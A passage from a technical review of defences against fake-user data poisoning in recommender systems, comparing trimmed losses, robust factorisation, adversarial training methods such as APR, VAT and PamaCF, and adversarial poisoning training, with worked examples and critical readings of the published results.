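The loss of accuracy was clearer. The average error on held-out ratings rose from 0.67 stars without trimming to 0.69 with 20 per cent trimmed and about 0.75 with 50 per cent trimmed. The project considers anything much above 0.7 unlikely to be acceptable, which rules out the heavy trimming that stopped small attacks. It proposes switching at random between a lightly trimmed model and an untrimmed one, with the proportions depending on how much the operator minds manipulation and how costly fake accounts are. An operator who cared only about manipulation would do best to mix 20 and 50 per cent trimming, because each works against attack sizes that the other handles badly.

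In *A Robust Bayesian Probabilistic Matrix Factorization Model for Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, Yu, Sun and Zhang (2019) chose unpopular films as targets, and the shifts were much larger. They used 100,000 MovieLens ratings from 943 users. In an average attack with 2 per cent fake users, each rating 3 per cent of the films, predictions rose by 0.86 stars under least trimmed squares and by 0.80 under an M-estimator. With 10 per cent fake users, the shifts were 1.19 and 1.16. The average film in this data has 59 ratings and the larger attack adds 94 to a target, so fake ratings outnumber honest ones on any target of below-average popularity.

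These results also cast doubt on Cheng and Hurley's ranking of the two methods. Least trimmed squares had the larger shift in all ten average attacks on the MovieLens data, but the smaller shift in nine of ten on a sample of Netflix ratings.

Yu and colleagues' own defence kept the shift between 0.29 and 0.42 stars in every test. It flags users who tend to rate unpopular films, then treats the little-rated film that these users have rated most often as the target. Training ignores the flagged users' ratings of that film and keeps their other ratings. This method protects much better but is no longer attack-agnostic, because it assumes that the fake users share an unpopular target and choose their other films in an unusual way.

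Pang, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Unorganized Malicious Attacks Detection*, consider a different threat, in which many sellers each buy a few fake ratings for their own targets and follow no common template. Their method splits the rating table into three parts that add up to it:

- X contains genuine preferences and has low rank, meaning that short user and item vectors can reproduce it.
- Y contains the distortions from attacks and is zero almost everywhere.
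- Z contains small random noise.

The optimisation searches for a simple X and a Y with few nonzero entries, and flags any user who has a nonzero entry in Y. This doesn't require knowing what fake profiles look like, but Pang and colleagues define the threat as one in which only a limited number of fake users may attack any one item. An item with thirty fake ratings and five honest ones would fit this definition poorly, because the honest ratings would be the rare deviations.

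The *RGNMR* algorithm repeatedly fits a factorisation to a table with corrupted entries and removes entries that look like outliers. Vaknin Laufer and Nadler (2025) prove that it recovers the true table under suitable assumptions. It can work with vectors that are longer than necessary, which is useful because an operator does not know the right length in advance. *Robust Matrix Completion for Discrete Rating-Scale Data* (2024) adapts robust methods to ratings that can take only a few values, such as whole stars, and is intended for handling fake profiles.

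### How much plain factorisation withstands

A robust loss is worth using only if it improves on ordinary matrix factorisation, which already has some resistance to poisoning. *Stability of Matrix Factorization for Collaborative Filtering* (Wang and Xu, 2012) derives limits on how far fake users can push its predictions from the truth. The paper assumes that r taste factors fully explain the genuine ratings, that the known ratings are a uniformly random sample of the table, and that training finds the best possible vectors. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice. For instance, the known ratings are not a uniformly random sample, because both genuine users and attackers choose what to rate.

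Wang and Xu use the root mean square error (RMSE) as their measure, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and true ratings over the whole table. They distinguish two kinds of attack. In a targeted attack, each fake profile matches a genuine pattern of taste except on a few target items. They count average and bandwagon attacks as targeted. In a mass attack, such as a random attack, many of a fake user's ratings can be far from any genuine pattern.

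For targeted attacks, they prove with high probability that

RMSE ≤ 4k·√(s·f / N) + C·k·((n + f)·r·log(n + f) / N)^(1/4)

where ratings run from −k to k, f is the number of fake users, s is the largest number of targets that any of them has, N is the number of known ratings and n is the number of genuine users. C is a constant with no stated value. Subtracting three from ratings of one to five stars puts them between −2 and 2, so k is 2. With 181 fake users (3 per cent of 6,040), five targets and a million ratings, the first term is 8 × √(905 / 1,000,000), or about 0.24 stars.

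The second term accounts for the limited number of ratings and can be much larger than the first. For the same data with r set to 10, it is about 1.7C, so the bound is informative about this dataset only if C is small. Both terms shrink as the number of ratings grows.

The attack could succeed completely even with an RMSE of 0.24 stars. The dataset has about 3,700 films, five of which are targets. If the attack raised the predicted ratings of all five from one star to five for every user and left every other prediction exactly right, the RMSE would be 4 × √(5 / 3,700), or 0.15. A top-ten list depends on the order of the predictions, so those five films would take half the places on every user's list.

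Yu and colleagues' results also show that average error is a poor measure of how far an attack shifts the predictions for its target. Across all their attacks on the MovieLens data, least trimmed squares had an RMSE between 0.961 and 0.969 on held-out ratings, while the target's predictions shifted by 0.61 to 1.28 stars. An unpopular film has so few held-out ratings that large errors on it barely change the average. Li and colleagues suggest watching accuracy metrics for unusual changes as a possible defence, but an operator would have to watch them item by item to notice an attack like this.

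For mass attacks, Wang and Xu prove that genuine users' predictions stay accurate if the number of fake users is below

(√n / (κ²·r)) × (the average squared rating / k²)

where κ compares the strongest of the r patterns of taste with the weakest and is at least 1. Below this threshold, most of the error falls on the fake users' own predictions, which do no harm. With 6,040 genuine users, ten factors and the most favourable values of everything else, the threshold is 7.8, so the proof covers at most seven fake users. It also requires more than about 13 per cent of the table to be filled in for a catalogue of this size, and the MovieLens data fills 4.5 per cent.

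The proof requires these conditions, but factorisation may tolerate more in practice. Wang and Xu also ran simulations with 1,000 users, 1,000 items and ten factors. As they added fake users, the overall error stayed low under targeted attacks but rose considerably under mass attacks. With few mass attackers, the error was far lower for genuine users than for fake ones, but this difference eventually disappeared as the number of attackers grew.

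Wang and Xu repeat Cheng and Hurley's warning, from another 2010 paper, that factorisation may look robust because the common attacks exploit weaknesses of similarity-based recommenders instead. Certified defences, which come later, avoid the problem with averages by limiting how far an attack can change the recommendations.

### Trimming with other models

The idea of trimming does not depend on user and item vectors. Hidano and Kiyomoto (2020), in *Recommender Systems Robust to Data Poisoning using Trim Learning*, adapt a method that Jagielski and colleagues designed for linear regression. Its general form works with any loss L:

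choose the model's parameters and a set of N training examples so that L on those examples is as small as possible

where N is the number of genuine examples. Hidano and Kiyomoto's version for matrix factorisation drops whole users and whole items. They expect fake users to fit badly, and they expect the items that those users rate to become harder to predict for everyone.

In each round, the algorithm first fits vectors for the kept users and items. It then fits vectors for the dropped users using the kept items, and for the dropped items using the kept users, so that every user and item has an error to compare. Finally, it chooses again which users and items to keep. Training ends when this choice stops changing.

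Hidano and Kiyomoto tested this on a million MovieLens ratings and compared it with Mehta's PCA detector. The table gives the share of fake users that each method removed when there were 10 per cent as many fake users as genuine ones. "Filler" is the share of the catalogue that each fake user rated as camouflage. In the obfuscated attack, the fake users choose their camouflage from popular items.

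| Attack | Trim learning, 5% filler | Trim learning, 10% filler | PCA, 10% filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 94.1% | 1.0% |
| Average | 75.7% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Bandwagon | 31.8% | 85.9% | 77.0% |
| Obfuscated | 33.3% | 92.1% | 11.1% |

PCA's failure against random attacks is odd, because it was built to find profiles without any consistent taste, so the comparison may understate how well it works. More importantly, Hidano and Kiyomoto set the number of users to drop equal to the true number of fake users (604 in these tests), which no operator would know. Against bandwagon profiles with 5 per cent filler, the method therefore dropped about 410 genuine users and missed the same number of fake ones. They also set the number of dropped items to match the attacker's filler and target, which makes sense only if all fake users rate the same items. They do not report how the defence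 affects recommendation accuracy or the target's ranking.

The published least trimmed squares algorithm works only with matrix factorisation, and *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* describes the method as limited in this way. But the loss itself needs only a prediction to compare with each known rating, so an operator could also train AutoRec, which predicts ratings, with a trimmed loss or an M-estimator. Neither can be used with plain item-based similarity, because it isn't trained by minimising a loss.

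The same paper places *Robust Matrix Factorization for Collaborative Filtering in Recommender Systems* (Bampis, Rusu and colleagues, 2017) in the same category and compares its method with least trimmed squares under seven attacks (results that belong with retraining at recommendation time). This method is tied much more closely to factorisation, because it changes the model itself. Ordinary factorisation learns separate tables of user and item vectors, whereas projective factorisation learns a single table W and approximates the rating table R by W·Wᵀ·R. Training chooses W to bring this product as close as possible to the known ratings, typically in squared error. If the columns of R are users, each user's vector is a weighted sum of that user's ratings, so training does not have to learn it separately.

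Bampis and colleagues start from a version that requires W to be non-negative and remove that requirement. In their abstract, they describe their results on two popular datasets as stable and dependent on few parameters, but they do not mention fake users. The word "robust" in the title is therefore not evidence of protection against poisoning.

Trimming is harder to apply to clicks. With BPR, a large loss on a pair of items may mean that the click is fake, that a genuine user clicked something unusual, or that the user would have liked the unclicked item too. In LightGCN, a fake user left out of the loss still affects other embeddings through their links in the graph.

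A more basic problem for trimmed losses is that LightGCN tends to learn fake data first, which Mu and colleagues exploited in Trust-GRS. A defence that dropped the examples with the highest losses early in training would mostly remove genuine clicks and keep the fake ones.

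## Adversarial training on user and item embeddings

Adversarial training keeps all ratings and clicks without trying to identify the fake ones. It trains the recommender so that small changes to its user and item embeddings hardly affect its rankings, in the hope that the changes fake users cause will hardly affect the rankings either. It needs no labels or attack template, and it works naturally with clicks, which trimmed losses handle badly.

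### How APR trains a recommender

The standard version is adversarial personalised ranking (APR), which He, He and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation*. It builds on BPR, which *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality* (2021) describes as the most widely adopted way of learning to rank items for recommendation. BPR turns a clicked item's lead over an unclicked one into a probability, and adds −ln(probability) to the loss. APR minimises

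L(Θ) + λ × L(Θ + Δ)

where L is the BPR loss and Θ stands for all the embeddings. Δ is a disturbance (the papers say "perturbation"), meaning the change to the embeddings, no larger than a limit ε, that makes L(Θ + Δ) as large as possible. The weight λ sets how much the disturbed loss counts, and is unrelated to the λ that keeps vectors small in ordinary matrix factorisation. This is a min-max problem, because training looks for the embeddings with the smallest loss under the disturbance that does the most damage.

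Finding the exact worst disturbance is too hard, so APR approximates it with a single step:

Δ = ε × Γ / ‖Γ‖

Γ is the gradient of the loss and points in the direction in which a small change to the embeddings raises the loss fastest. Dividing Γ by its length, ‖Γ‖, leaves only the direction. With MF, the user's vector and the two items' vectors each move a distance of ε. The clicked item's vector moves away from the user's vector, the unclicked item's vector moves towards the user's vector, and the user's vector turns from the clicked item towards the unclicked one.

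In a toy example where each vector is a single number, Ana's vector is 2, the vector for a film she has watched is 1, and the vector for a film she has not watched is 0.5. The table shows the effect of a disturbance with an ε of 0.1.

| | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1.9 |
| Watched film | 1 | 0.9 |
| Unwatched film | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Watched film's lead | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Probability that Ana prefers it | 0.73 | 0.64 |
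| BPR loss | 0.31 | 0.45 |

Full training works like this:

1. Train with plain BPR until the results have mostly stopped improving.
2. Draw a user, an item the user clicked and an item the user did not click.
3. Compute the disturbance for their current embeddings.
4. Adjust the embeddings to reduce the sum of the undisturbed and disturbed losses, then discard the disturbance.
5. Repeat from step 2 until accuracy on held-out data stops improving.

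He and colleagues begin with plain BPR because they think disturbances help only once a model has started to overfit, that is, to fit chance patterns in the training data that do not hold for new data.

The robustness tests disturbed the embeddings of a trained MF model and measured the fall in NDCG. On Gowalla, a set of check-ins from a location-based social network, random noise with ε at 0.4 lowered the NDCG of a BPR-trained model by 1.6 per cent, but a worst-case disturbance of the same size lowered it by 21.2 per cent. With ε at 0.5, the worst-case disturbance lowered NDCG by 26.3 per cent for the BPR-trained model and only 2.9 per cent for the APR-trained one. The protection weakened as disturbances grew, and with ε at 2 even the APR-trained model's NDCG fell by 29.2 per cent.

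### Do disturbed embeddings resemble an attack?

He et al. designed APR to make recommenders more accurate on new data, and the adversary in their tests changes embeddings directly. Later researchers adopted APR as a defence against fake users. They reason that poisoning does its damage by shifting the learned embeddings, so a model that ranks well under the worst shift of size ε should also rank well under any smaller shift, however the fake users caused it.

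One objection to APR is that it prepares the model for a different threat. Each disturbance to the embeddings lasts for one training step, whereas fake users stay in the data throughout training. APR also treats fake clicks as genuine. Whenever training samples a fake user's click on the target item, the model learns to rank the target above another item for that user and to keep that ranking when the embeddings are disturbed. This may strengthen the false preference.

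Another difficulty is that the size of the shift depends on how many genuine ratings a film has. In the earlier example with Ana and Ben, one fake account moved a film's number by 0.6 when the film had two genuine ratings, but by only 0.013 when it had 200. An ε large enough to cover the obscure film would be far too large for the popular one.

The two adversaries also differ in aim, since APR's disturbance makes users' clicked items rank lower in general, while a promotion attack raises one particular item. Their aims coincide when the target is the unclicked item in a comparison with a genuine user. The disturbance then moves the target's vector towards the user's, much as an attack would, and training pushes it back. But APR picks the unclicked item at random from a catalogue that may contain tens of thousands.

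Robustness to disturbed embeddings is weak evidence of robustness to fake users, though APR may still work against them. Adversarial poisoning training, which the next section covers, avoids much of the problem by adding simulated fake users to the training data.

### VAT: larger disturbances for well-fitted users

APR uses the same ε for every user. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving the Shortest Plank* that this lowers accuracy unnecessarily, because most attacks reach only a minority of users. A large ε worsens recommendations for users who were never at risk, while a small one leaves vulnerable users exposed.

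To find out which users are at risk, they poisoned the Gowalla data with random and bandwagon attacks and trained MF and LightGCN on it for 300 epochs. Every 30 epochs, they checked which users had a target item in their top 50. Most users never had one, and almost none had one at all ten checks. Most of the users who were affected at some point moved in and out of the affected group several times. A fixed list of vulnerable users, based for example on how many places they had visited, would therefore be of little use.

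With LightGCN, users whom the model fitted well at the time (those with a low training loss) were more likely to have a target item in their lists than users it fitted poorly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the way a fake user links a genuine user to the target, by clicking the target and some of the same items as the genuine user. A model that has learned the genuine user's connections in detail has probably learned this link too. In one example, the cosine similarity between a user's embedding and the target's (1 means that they point the same way) was 0.76 for a well-fitted user and 0.53 for a poorly fitted one.

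Their method, vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VAT), keeps APR's objective but gives each user a separate limit of ρ × g. The constant ρ is the same for everyone, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that should be larger for users with a lower loss. The paper prints this formula:

g = σ(average loss / (user's loss − average loss))

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. As printed, the formula does the opposite of what the text describes. A user with half the average loss gets σ(−2) = 0.12, and a user with twice the average gets σ(1) = 0.73. This is probably a misprint, but reversing the sign would not repair the formula completely. It also jumps at the average, so that users 10 per cent below it and 10 per cent above it get values near opposite ends of the range. Anyone who reimplements VAT from the paper should check the formula against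 the released code.

### PamaCF: larger disturbances for longer embeddings

In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) propose personalised magnitude adversarial collaborative filtering (PamaCF), which sets each user's limit by the length of the user's embedding.

They trained MF on Gowalla data containing a random attack and followed five users whose embeddings, as Zhang and colleagues show in the published version, ranged in length from 2.1 to 11.9. Each user's NDCG rose as the disturbance grew, up to a maximum that differed between users, and then fell sharply. The theory behind PamaCF implies that users with longer embeddings can tolerate larger disturbances. PamaCF therefore limits the disturbance to ρ × c, where

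c = σ((length of the user's embedding − average length) / average length)

For a user with half the average length, this is σ(−0.5) = 0.38. The next table shows the calculation for three users, assuming an average length of 6 and ρ = 0.9.

| Embedding length | Coefficient c | Largest disturbance | As a share of the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (half the average) | 0.38 | 0.34 | 11% |
| 6 (the average) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 7.5% |
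| 12 (twice the average) | 0.73 | 0.66 | 5.5% |

The user with the longest embedding gets the largest absolute disturbance but the smallest relative to the embedding's length. The coefficient never falls below σ(−1) = 0.27, so even users with very short embeddings, who might include newcomers, get a noticeable disturbance.

PamaCF and VAT may often single out the same users, since a longer user embedding widens the score margins of that user's clicked items over unclicked ones and so tends to lower the loss. Neither method adapts the size of the perturbation to the item. In PamaCF, the user's coefficient also sets the perturbation limit for both items in a comparison, however many clicks each has, so APR's difficulty with unpopular items remains.

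### What PamaCF's theory proves

The theory describes a recommender with a single item, which each user either likes or dislikes. The initial embeddings of users who like the item are drawn from a normal distribution around a mean vector, and those of users who dislike it are drawn from one around the opposite vector. The item's embedding starts as the average of all the users' embeddings, with the signs reversed for users who dislike it. The model predicts that a user likes the item if the dot product of the user's and item's embeddings is positive, and the error is the probability that the prediction is wrong.

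Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of continuing after some ordinary training. They prove that one epoch of adversarial training leaves a lower error than one more ordinary epoch, if the users' embeddings are tightly clustered and

ε < (the shorter of the user's embedding and the average vector) / (η × λ)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A second theorem extends the result to data with fake users, as long as no number in a fake user's embedding exceeds a set bound. Two more give upper and lower limits on how much the error falls in each epoch. Both limits rise with ε, which is the argument for making each user's disturbance as large as that user can tolerate.

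The comparison favours adversarial training for a reason unrelated to disturbances. APR's objective counts the loss 1 + λ times, so it takes larger steps than ordinary training at the same learning rate. The proof holds even when ε is zero and there is no adversary. In the example with Ana's two films, one step of plain BPR with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the watched film's lead from 1.00 to 1.22. Counting the same loss twice, without any disturbance, raises it to 1.45, and APR with λ at 1 and ε at 0.1 raises it to 1.51. About four fifths of APR's advantage here comes from the double counting, which an operator could match by increasing the learning rate.

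In the theory, the disturbance can contribute even less. It enters through a factor of 1 / (1 − ηλε / length). For an embedding of length 6.8, a learning rate of 0.01, λ at 1 and ε at 0.9, this factor is about 1.001, while counting the loss twice contributes a factor of 2. With these values, ε can be as high as 680. In He and colleagues' experiments, accuracy collapsed once ε exceeded about 1, so something other than this condition limits the disturbance in practice. The formula for many items is stricter because it adds a term for every item the user has clicked, but for a typical Gowalla user with 34 check-ins it would still allow an ε of about 20.

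Under the theorem for poisoned data, adversarial training does better than ordinary training on the same data. The theorem gives no bound on how much fake users can change anyone's recommendations. The model also has only one item, so there is no ranking in which a target item could rise.

The extension to real recommenders covers any loss that depends on the product of a user vector and an item vector, which includes MF trained with BPR. It fits LightGCN less well because the proof assumes that a user's vector changes only through the items it is multiplied by, whereas LightGCN mixes each embedding with its neighbours' before taking the product. The theory does not cover neural matrix factorisation (NeurMF), which combines MF with a multi-layer neural network, because NeurMF does not score items by a simple product.

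He et al. point out that APR works with any model whose scores change smoothly with its parameters. That would include an autoencoder, although the perturbation would then have to act on the network's weights. PamaCF's coefficient needs an embedding for each user, which the best version of AutoRec lacks. VAT needs only a loss for each user, so it could work with CDAE, which reconstructs one user's click history at a time. None of the three methods can be used with plain item-based similarity.

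### How many targets got through

Both 2024 papers used Gowalla check-ins, Yelp business reviews and news clicks from the MIND dataset. They added 1 per cent fake users to promote five items that had not previously appeared in any user's top 50. Besides random and bandwagon attacks, they ran two that optimise the fake profiles. The DP attack targets deep-learning recommenders, and the Rev attack nests one optimisation inside another, as Li and colleagues' attack does. None of the attackers knew which model they were attacking.

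The next table shows the percentage of genuine users with a target in their top 50, averaged over the five targets, for MF on Gowalla. The figure after ± is the standard deviation between runs. SharpCF, from *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023), refines APR. The VAT row comes from a different paper than the other rows, but the two papers report identical figures for the methods they share.

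| Training method | Random | Bandwagon | DP | Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MF | 0.148 ± 0.030 | 0.120 ± 0.027 | 0.201 ± 0.020 | 0.246 ± 0.097 |
| APR | 0.201 ± 0.091 | 0.184 ± 0.067 | 0.034 ± 0.021 | 0.261 ± 0.063 |
| SharpCF | 0.204 ± 0.037 | 0.169 ± 0.031 | 0.303 ± 0.024 | 0.350 ± 0.111 |
| VAT | 0.121 ± 0.028 | 0.101 ± 0.038 | 0.028 ± 0.007 | 0.103 ± 0.048 |
| PamaCF | 0.070 ± 0.028 | 0.064 ± 0.026 | 0.021 ± 0.011 | 0.079 ± 0.039 |

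APR cut the DP attack's success by 83 per cent, a difference far larger than the variation between runs. It did not help against the other three attacks. Their average success was higher against APR than against plain MF, but the standard deviations are so wide that this may be chance. With SharpCF, average attack success was higher than with plain MF against every attack. Zhang and colleagues write that adversarial methods defend stably across attacks, but their table supports this only for PamaCF, not for APR or SharpCF.

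APR was no more consistent on the other datasets. On Yelp, its average was lower than plain MF's under all four attacks. On MIND, it cut the bandwagon attack's success from 0.169 to 0.068 per cent, but the random attack's success rose from 0.032 to 0.083 per cent, with standard deviations small enough to suggest that APR made that attack more effective.

These figures are percentages, not fractions. The recall figures in the same paper, such as 11.35, carry the same label and can only be percentages. A value of 0.201 therefore means about two users in a thousand. Gowalla has 29,858 users, so the random attacker registered about 300 fake accounts and got the average target into about 44 people's top 50 recommendations. PamaCF reduced that to about 21 people. By comparison, Lai and colleagues' MetaC put its targets into the top ten for more than 60 per cent of users, though it benefited from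 knowledge of the model.

Zhang and colleagues report in the introduction to their PamaCF paper that the method reduced the average success of attacks by 44.92 per cent compared with the best existing defence. The results section gives 49.92 per cent, and the 11 reductions listed for MF average 48.9 per cent. Because the success rates were already small, those 11 reductions average only about 0.04 percentage points in absolute terms, or four users in 10,000. The largest relative reduction, 95 per cent, was for the DP attack on MIND, where the best existing defence had already held the rate to 0.008 per cent. In the random and bandwagon attacks on Gowalla, the "best existing defence" was plain MF, because every existing defence, including the detector GraphRfi, did worse on average.

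PamaCF also did well on other models. The next table gives the percentage of users with a target in their top 50 on Gowalla.

| Model and attack | No defence | APR | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN, random | 0.234 | 0.089 | 0.053 |
| LightGCN, bandwagon | 0.639 | 0.332 | 0.194 |
| LightGCN, DP | 0.231 | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| LightGCN, Rev | 0.718 | 0.655 | 0.336 |
| NeurMF, random | 0.404 | 0.094 | 0.074 |
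| NeurMF, bandwagon | 0.887 | 0.477 | 0.168 |
| NeurMF, DP | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| NeurMF, Rev | 0.210 | 0.426 | 0.186 |

The reduction on NeurMF suggests that scaling disturbances by embedding length can help even where the theory does not apply. However, for the Rev attack, the difference is small and well within the variation between runs.

APR's results depend heavily on the combination of model and attack. Against the DP attack, it reduced targets' appearances by 83 per cent on MF, 18 per cent on LightGCN and 2 per cent on NeurMF. Against the random attack, it reduced them by 77 per cent on NeurMF, 62 per cent on LightGCN and not at all on MF. An operator could not have predicted APR's effect on one model from a test on another, even though all three learn user and item embeddings.

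The strongest attack in either paper was the Rev attack on LightGCN with the Yelp data. Without a defence, the average target reached 1.76 per cent of users, or about 560 people. APR reduced this to 1.14 per cent and VAT to 0.93 per cent, or about 290 people. Against a random attack on the same model and data, VAT reduced the rate from 0.38 to 0.08 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also tested VAT against an adaptive version of the DP attack, using MF on Gowalla. With VAT, targets reached 0.033 per cent of users, compared with 0.049 per cent for the next-best defence and 0.201 per cent with no defence. They describe VAT as performing better here than against the ordinary DP attack. Its advantage over the next-best defence was larger, but targets reached slightly more users than the 0.028 per cent in the ordinary attack. The result is encouraging because few defences in this field have been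 tested against an adaptive attacker. However, it covers only one attack, on one model and one dataset, and they could not adapt the Rev attack because it depends too closely on the recommender's loss function. SharpAP, one of the newer attacks covered in a later section, provides a further test of PamaCF.

The same group produced the results for VAT and PamaCF, using mostly the same experimental set-up, so the two sets of results are not independent. On Gowalla, fewer target items reached users' recommendations with PamaCF than with VAT under all four attacks, for both MF and LightGCN.

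### Why accuracy rose

Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures, but it made recommender models more accurate even without an attack. He et al. report an average improvement of 11.2 per cent over BPR in hit ratio and NDCG. In the PamaCF paper, Recall@20 for MF on clean Gowalla data rose from 11.35 per cent to 13.06 per cent with APR and 13.48 per cent with PamaCF.

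The contrast arises partly because "adversarial training" means different things in the two fields. For image classifiers, it usually means altering the input, because an attacker would subtly change a picture to fool a finished model. APR alters the model's parameters instead, since even a slight change to a user's identity number would make it a different user. This has more in common with regularisation, which discourages overfitting. SharpCF makes the connection explicit by using sharpness-aware minimisation, a general training technique that looks for parameters around which the loss stays low. There is no particular reason to expect the trade-off found with images to apply here.

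Recommenders also have a lot of overfitting for adversarial training to correct. He and colleagues' version of the Gowalla dataset has about 107,000 users and places. MF learns a vector of 64 numbers for each, or 6.8 million numbers in total, from 1.25 million check-ins. A disturbance with ε at 1 reduced the plain model's NDCG on held-out data by 55.4 per cent, but its accuracy on the training comparisons by only 5.1 per cent. He and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's fit to the training data did not generalise.

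Other evidence supports this explanation. After 1,000 epochs of BPR, another 1,000 barely improved the model, while switching to APR raised the hit ratio at K = 100 on Yelp from 17.2 to 18.8 per cent. Extra training time cannot explain the gain. The improvement was smaller for models with short embeddings, which have less capacity to overfit. APR with 32 numbers per vector outperformed BPR with 64.

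He and colleagues also checked whether APR made the model more robust merely by lengthening its embeddings. Making every embedding longer reduces the effect of a disturbance of fixed size without changing any ranking, and embeddings did grow during APR training. But APR also made recommendations more accurate, which scaling all embeddings equally would not do, so it must have changed more than their length.

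The gains in the PamaCF paper are harder to interpret because the undefended models sometimes did better on poisoned data than on clean data. The table shows NDCG@20 on Gowalla as a percentage.

| Model | Clean, no defence | Clean, PamaCF | Rev attack, no defence | Rev attack, PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MF | 7.16 | 10.94 | 8.19 | 11.06 |
| LightGCN | 8.27 | 10.28 | 10.25 | 10.34 |
| NeurMF | 6.74 | 7.06 | 6.50 | 6.85 |

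PamaCF's improvement for LightGCN is 24 per cent on clean data but less than 1 per cent under the Rev attack. Fake users are unlikely to have made LightGCN's rankings 24 per cent better. The undefended models probably had worse settings or stopped training at a worse point in the clean runs, so most of the clean gain may reflect a weak baseline. For MF, the improvement is 53 per cent on clean data and 35 per cent under attack, which suggests a real benefit of uncertain size. NeurMF gained about 5 per cent in both cases, which is within the variation between runs.

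Higher accuracy is useful even without an attack, since it leaves extra computing time as the operator's only drawback. Each training step needs an extra gradient to find the disturbance, and then reduces two losses instead of one. However, higher accuracy does not imply better protection. With MF on Gowalla, SharpCF had higher recall than APR under all four attacks, but it let more targets through in three of them.

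### Choosing the size of the disturbance

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness returns when disturbances are too large. In He and colleagues' tests, APR with ε below 0.1 behaved much like plain BPR. It worked best with ε at about 0.5 and became far less accurate above 1. VAT gave its best recommendations with ρ between 0.5 and 0.8, and PamaCF with ρ between 0.7 and 0.9. Setting λ to 1 worked well in all three papers. Higher values made VAT's training less stable and PamaCF's recommendations less accurate.

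These ranges are similar, but all three papers tuned ε for similar datasets and models. The effect of a given ε depends on the length of the embeddings. For the five Gowalla users in the PamaCF paper, a disturbance of 0.5 would be 4 per cent of the length of the longest embedding and 24 per cent of the shortest. A model or dataset that produced embeddings ten times as long would need a different ε.

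PamaCF does not remove this problem, because its coefficient compares each user only with the average. If every embedding doubled in length, the coefficients would stay the same, so the disturbances would be half as large relative to the embeddings. An operator would still have to tune ρ for each new model and dataset.

Some methods may not transfer to other models or datasets, even with tuning. Both 2024 papers report that SharpCF's training was unstable with LightGCN and on the MIND dataset, so they give its results only for MF on the other two datasets.

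An operator can measure accuracy on held-out clicks but has no comparable measure of robustness to an unknown attack. This hardly mattered in the VAT tests on Gowalla, because protection levelled off once ρ passed 0.6, near the middle of the range that gave the best recommendations. On another dataset, tuning ρ for accuracy alone could leave the disturbance too small to protect anyone. Simulating attacks would reveal this, but APR's results with MF on Gowalla show the risk of simulating too few. APR would have looked excellent if tested only against the DP attack and useless if tested only against the random attack.

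## Adding and correcting training data

Operators can also add artificial users, fill in missing ratings or replace suspicious clicks in the training data before training the recommender. In principle, any model could learn from the changed data, but the methods for producing it run their calculations on a particular recommender, and those calculations are harder to transfer to other models.

### APT: adding users who lower the error

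Wu, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, share the objection that APR's disturbances do not resemble poisoning. Their own method, adversarial poisoning training (APT), adds users, as attackers do. They call these additions ERM users, after empirical risk minimisation, which means making the average loss on the training data as small as possible. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues write the objective as

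choose the model's parameters and n artificial users so that the loss on the original and artificial data together is as small as possible

The default for n is 50. In APR, an adversary raises the loss and training lowers it. In APT, both choices lower it.

As in an optimised attack, retraining the model for every candidate user would take too long. APT instead estimates each candidate's effect with an influence function, a tool from statistics that attackers also use. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation*, for instance, is a 2020 paper that uses one to choose fake data. The estimated change in the model's parameters is

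−H⁻¹ × g

where g is the gradient of the new user's loss. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss on the existing data, and measures how strongly that data resists a change.

In the toy example with Ana and Ben, only the film's number changes, so g and H are single numbers. For the producer's fake user, g is −12 and H is 12, so the estimated rise is 1.0, while the true rise is 0.6. With a hundred users like Ana and a hundred like Ben, the estimate is 0.0128 and the true rise is 0.0127. Influence estimates are therefore accurate when the new user is a tiny part of the evidence about an item, but much less accurate for the obscure items that are easiest to manipulate. Outside recommender systems, *Delta-Influence* reports that state-of-the-art influence functions often fail to trace a model's abnormal behaviour to the poisoned data that caused it.

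In a later paper, *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning for Robust Recommender Systems* (2023), Wu and colleagues use influence estimates for both attack and defence. Their attack, Infmix, generates realistic candidate profiles and keeps those that would do the most harm. The defence, APT, adds users who would lower the error. They tested Infmix against six recommender systems, but this doesn't show that APT protects all six.

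### Whose error does APT lower?

The operator doesn't know which ratings are fake, so the error that APT lowers includes the error on fake ratings. In the toy example with one fake user, training gives the film the number 0.10. Without the λ term, the number that best fits all three ratings is 0.11. An artificial user who moved the film's number to 0.11 would lower the error, but would also slightly raise Dan's prediction, which favours the attacker.

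Artificial users are more likely to help when most ratings are genuine, because artificial users who fit the majority then dilute the fake ones. If a film has five genuine ratings and thirty fake ones, the fake ratings are the majority. Zhang and colleagues object that APT treats fake users as a threat to recommendation quality, whereas many attackers want to promote a product and have no interest in making other recommendations worse.

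Wu and colleagues prove that APT "can boost the upper bound of poisoning robustness". They describe this as the first proof that adversarial training makes recommenders more robust. But an upper bound only limits how robust a model can be, so raising it allows for a more robust model without guaranteeing any minimum protection.

The influence estimate also assumes that the loss has second derivatives, H is invertible and training is close to a minimum. At an exact minimum, though, a tiny change in any direction leaves the loss the same, so the estimated effect on that loss would be zero for every candidate. The estimates can distinguish between candidates only if training has not quite finished, or if the loss that APT lowers differs from the one that training minimises, for example by leaving out the λ term.

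Wu and colleagues tested APT with five attacks on four datasets, taken from FilmTrust (a film-rating site), MovieLens and Yelp. They report that it improved robustness significantly more than the defences they compared it with, and usually made recommendations more accurate too. Their measure, robustness improvement, is

1 − (D − C) / (A − C)

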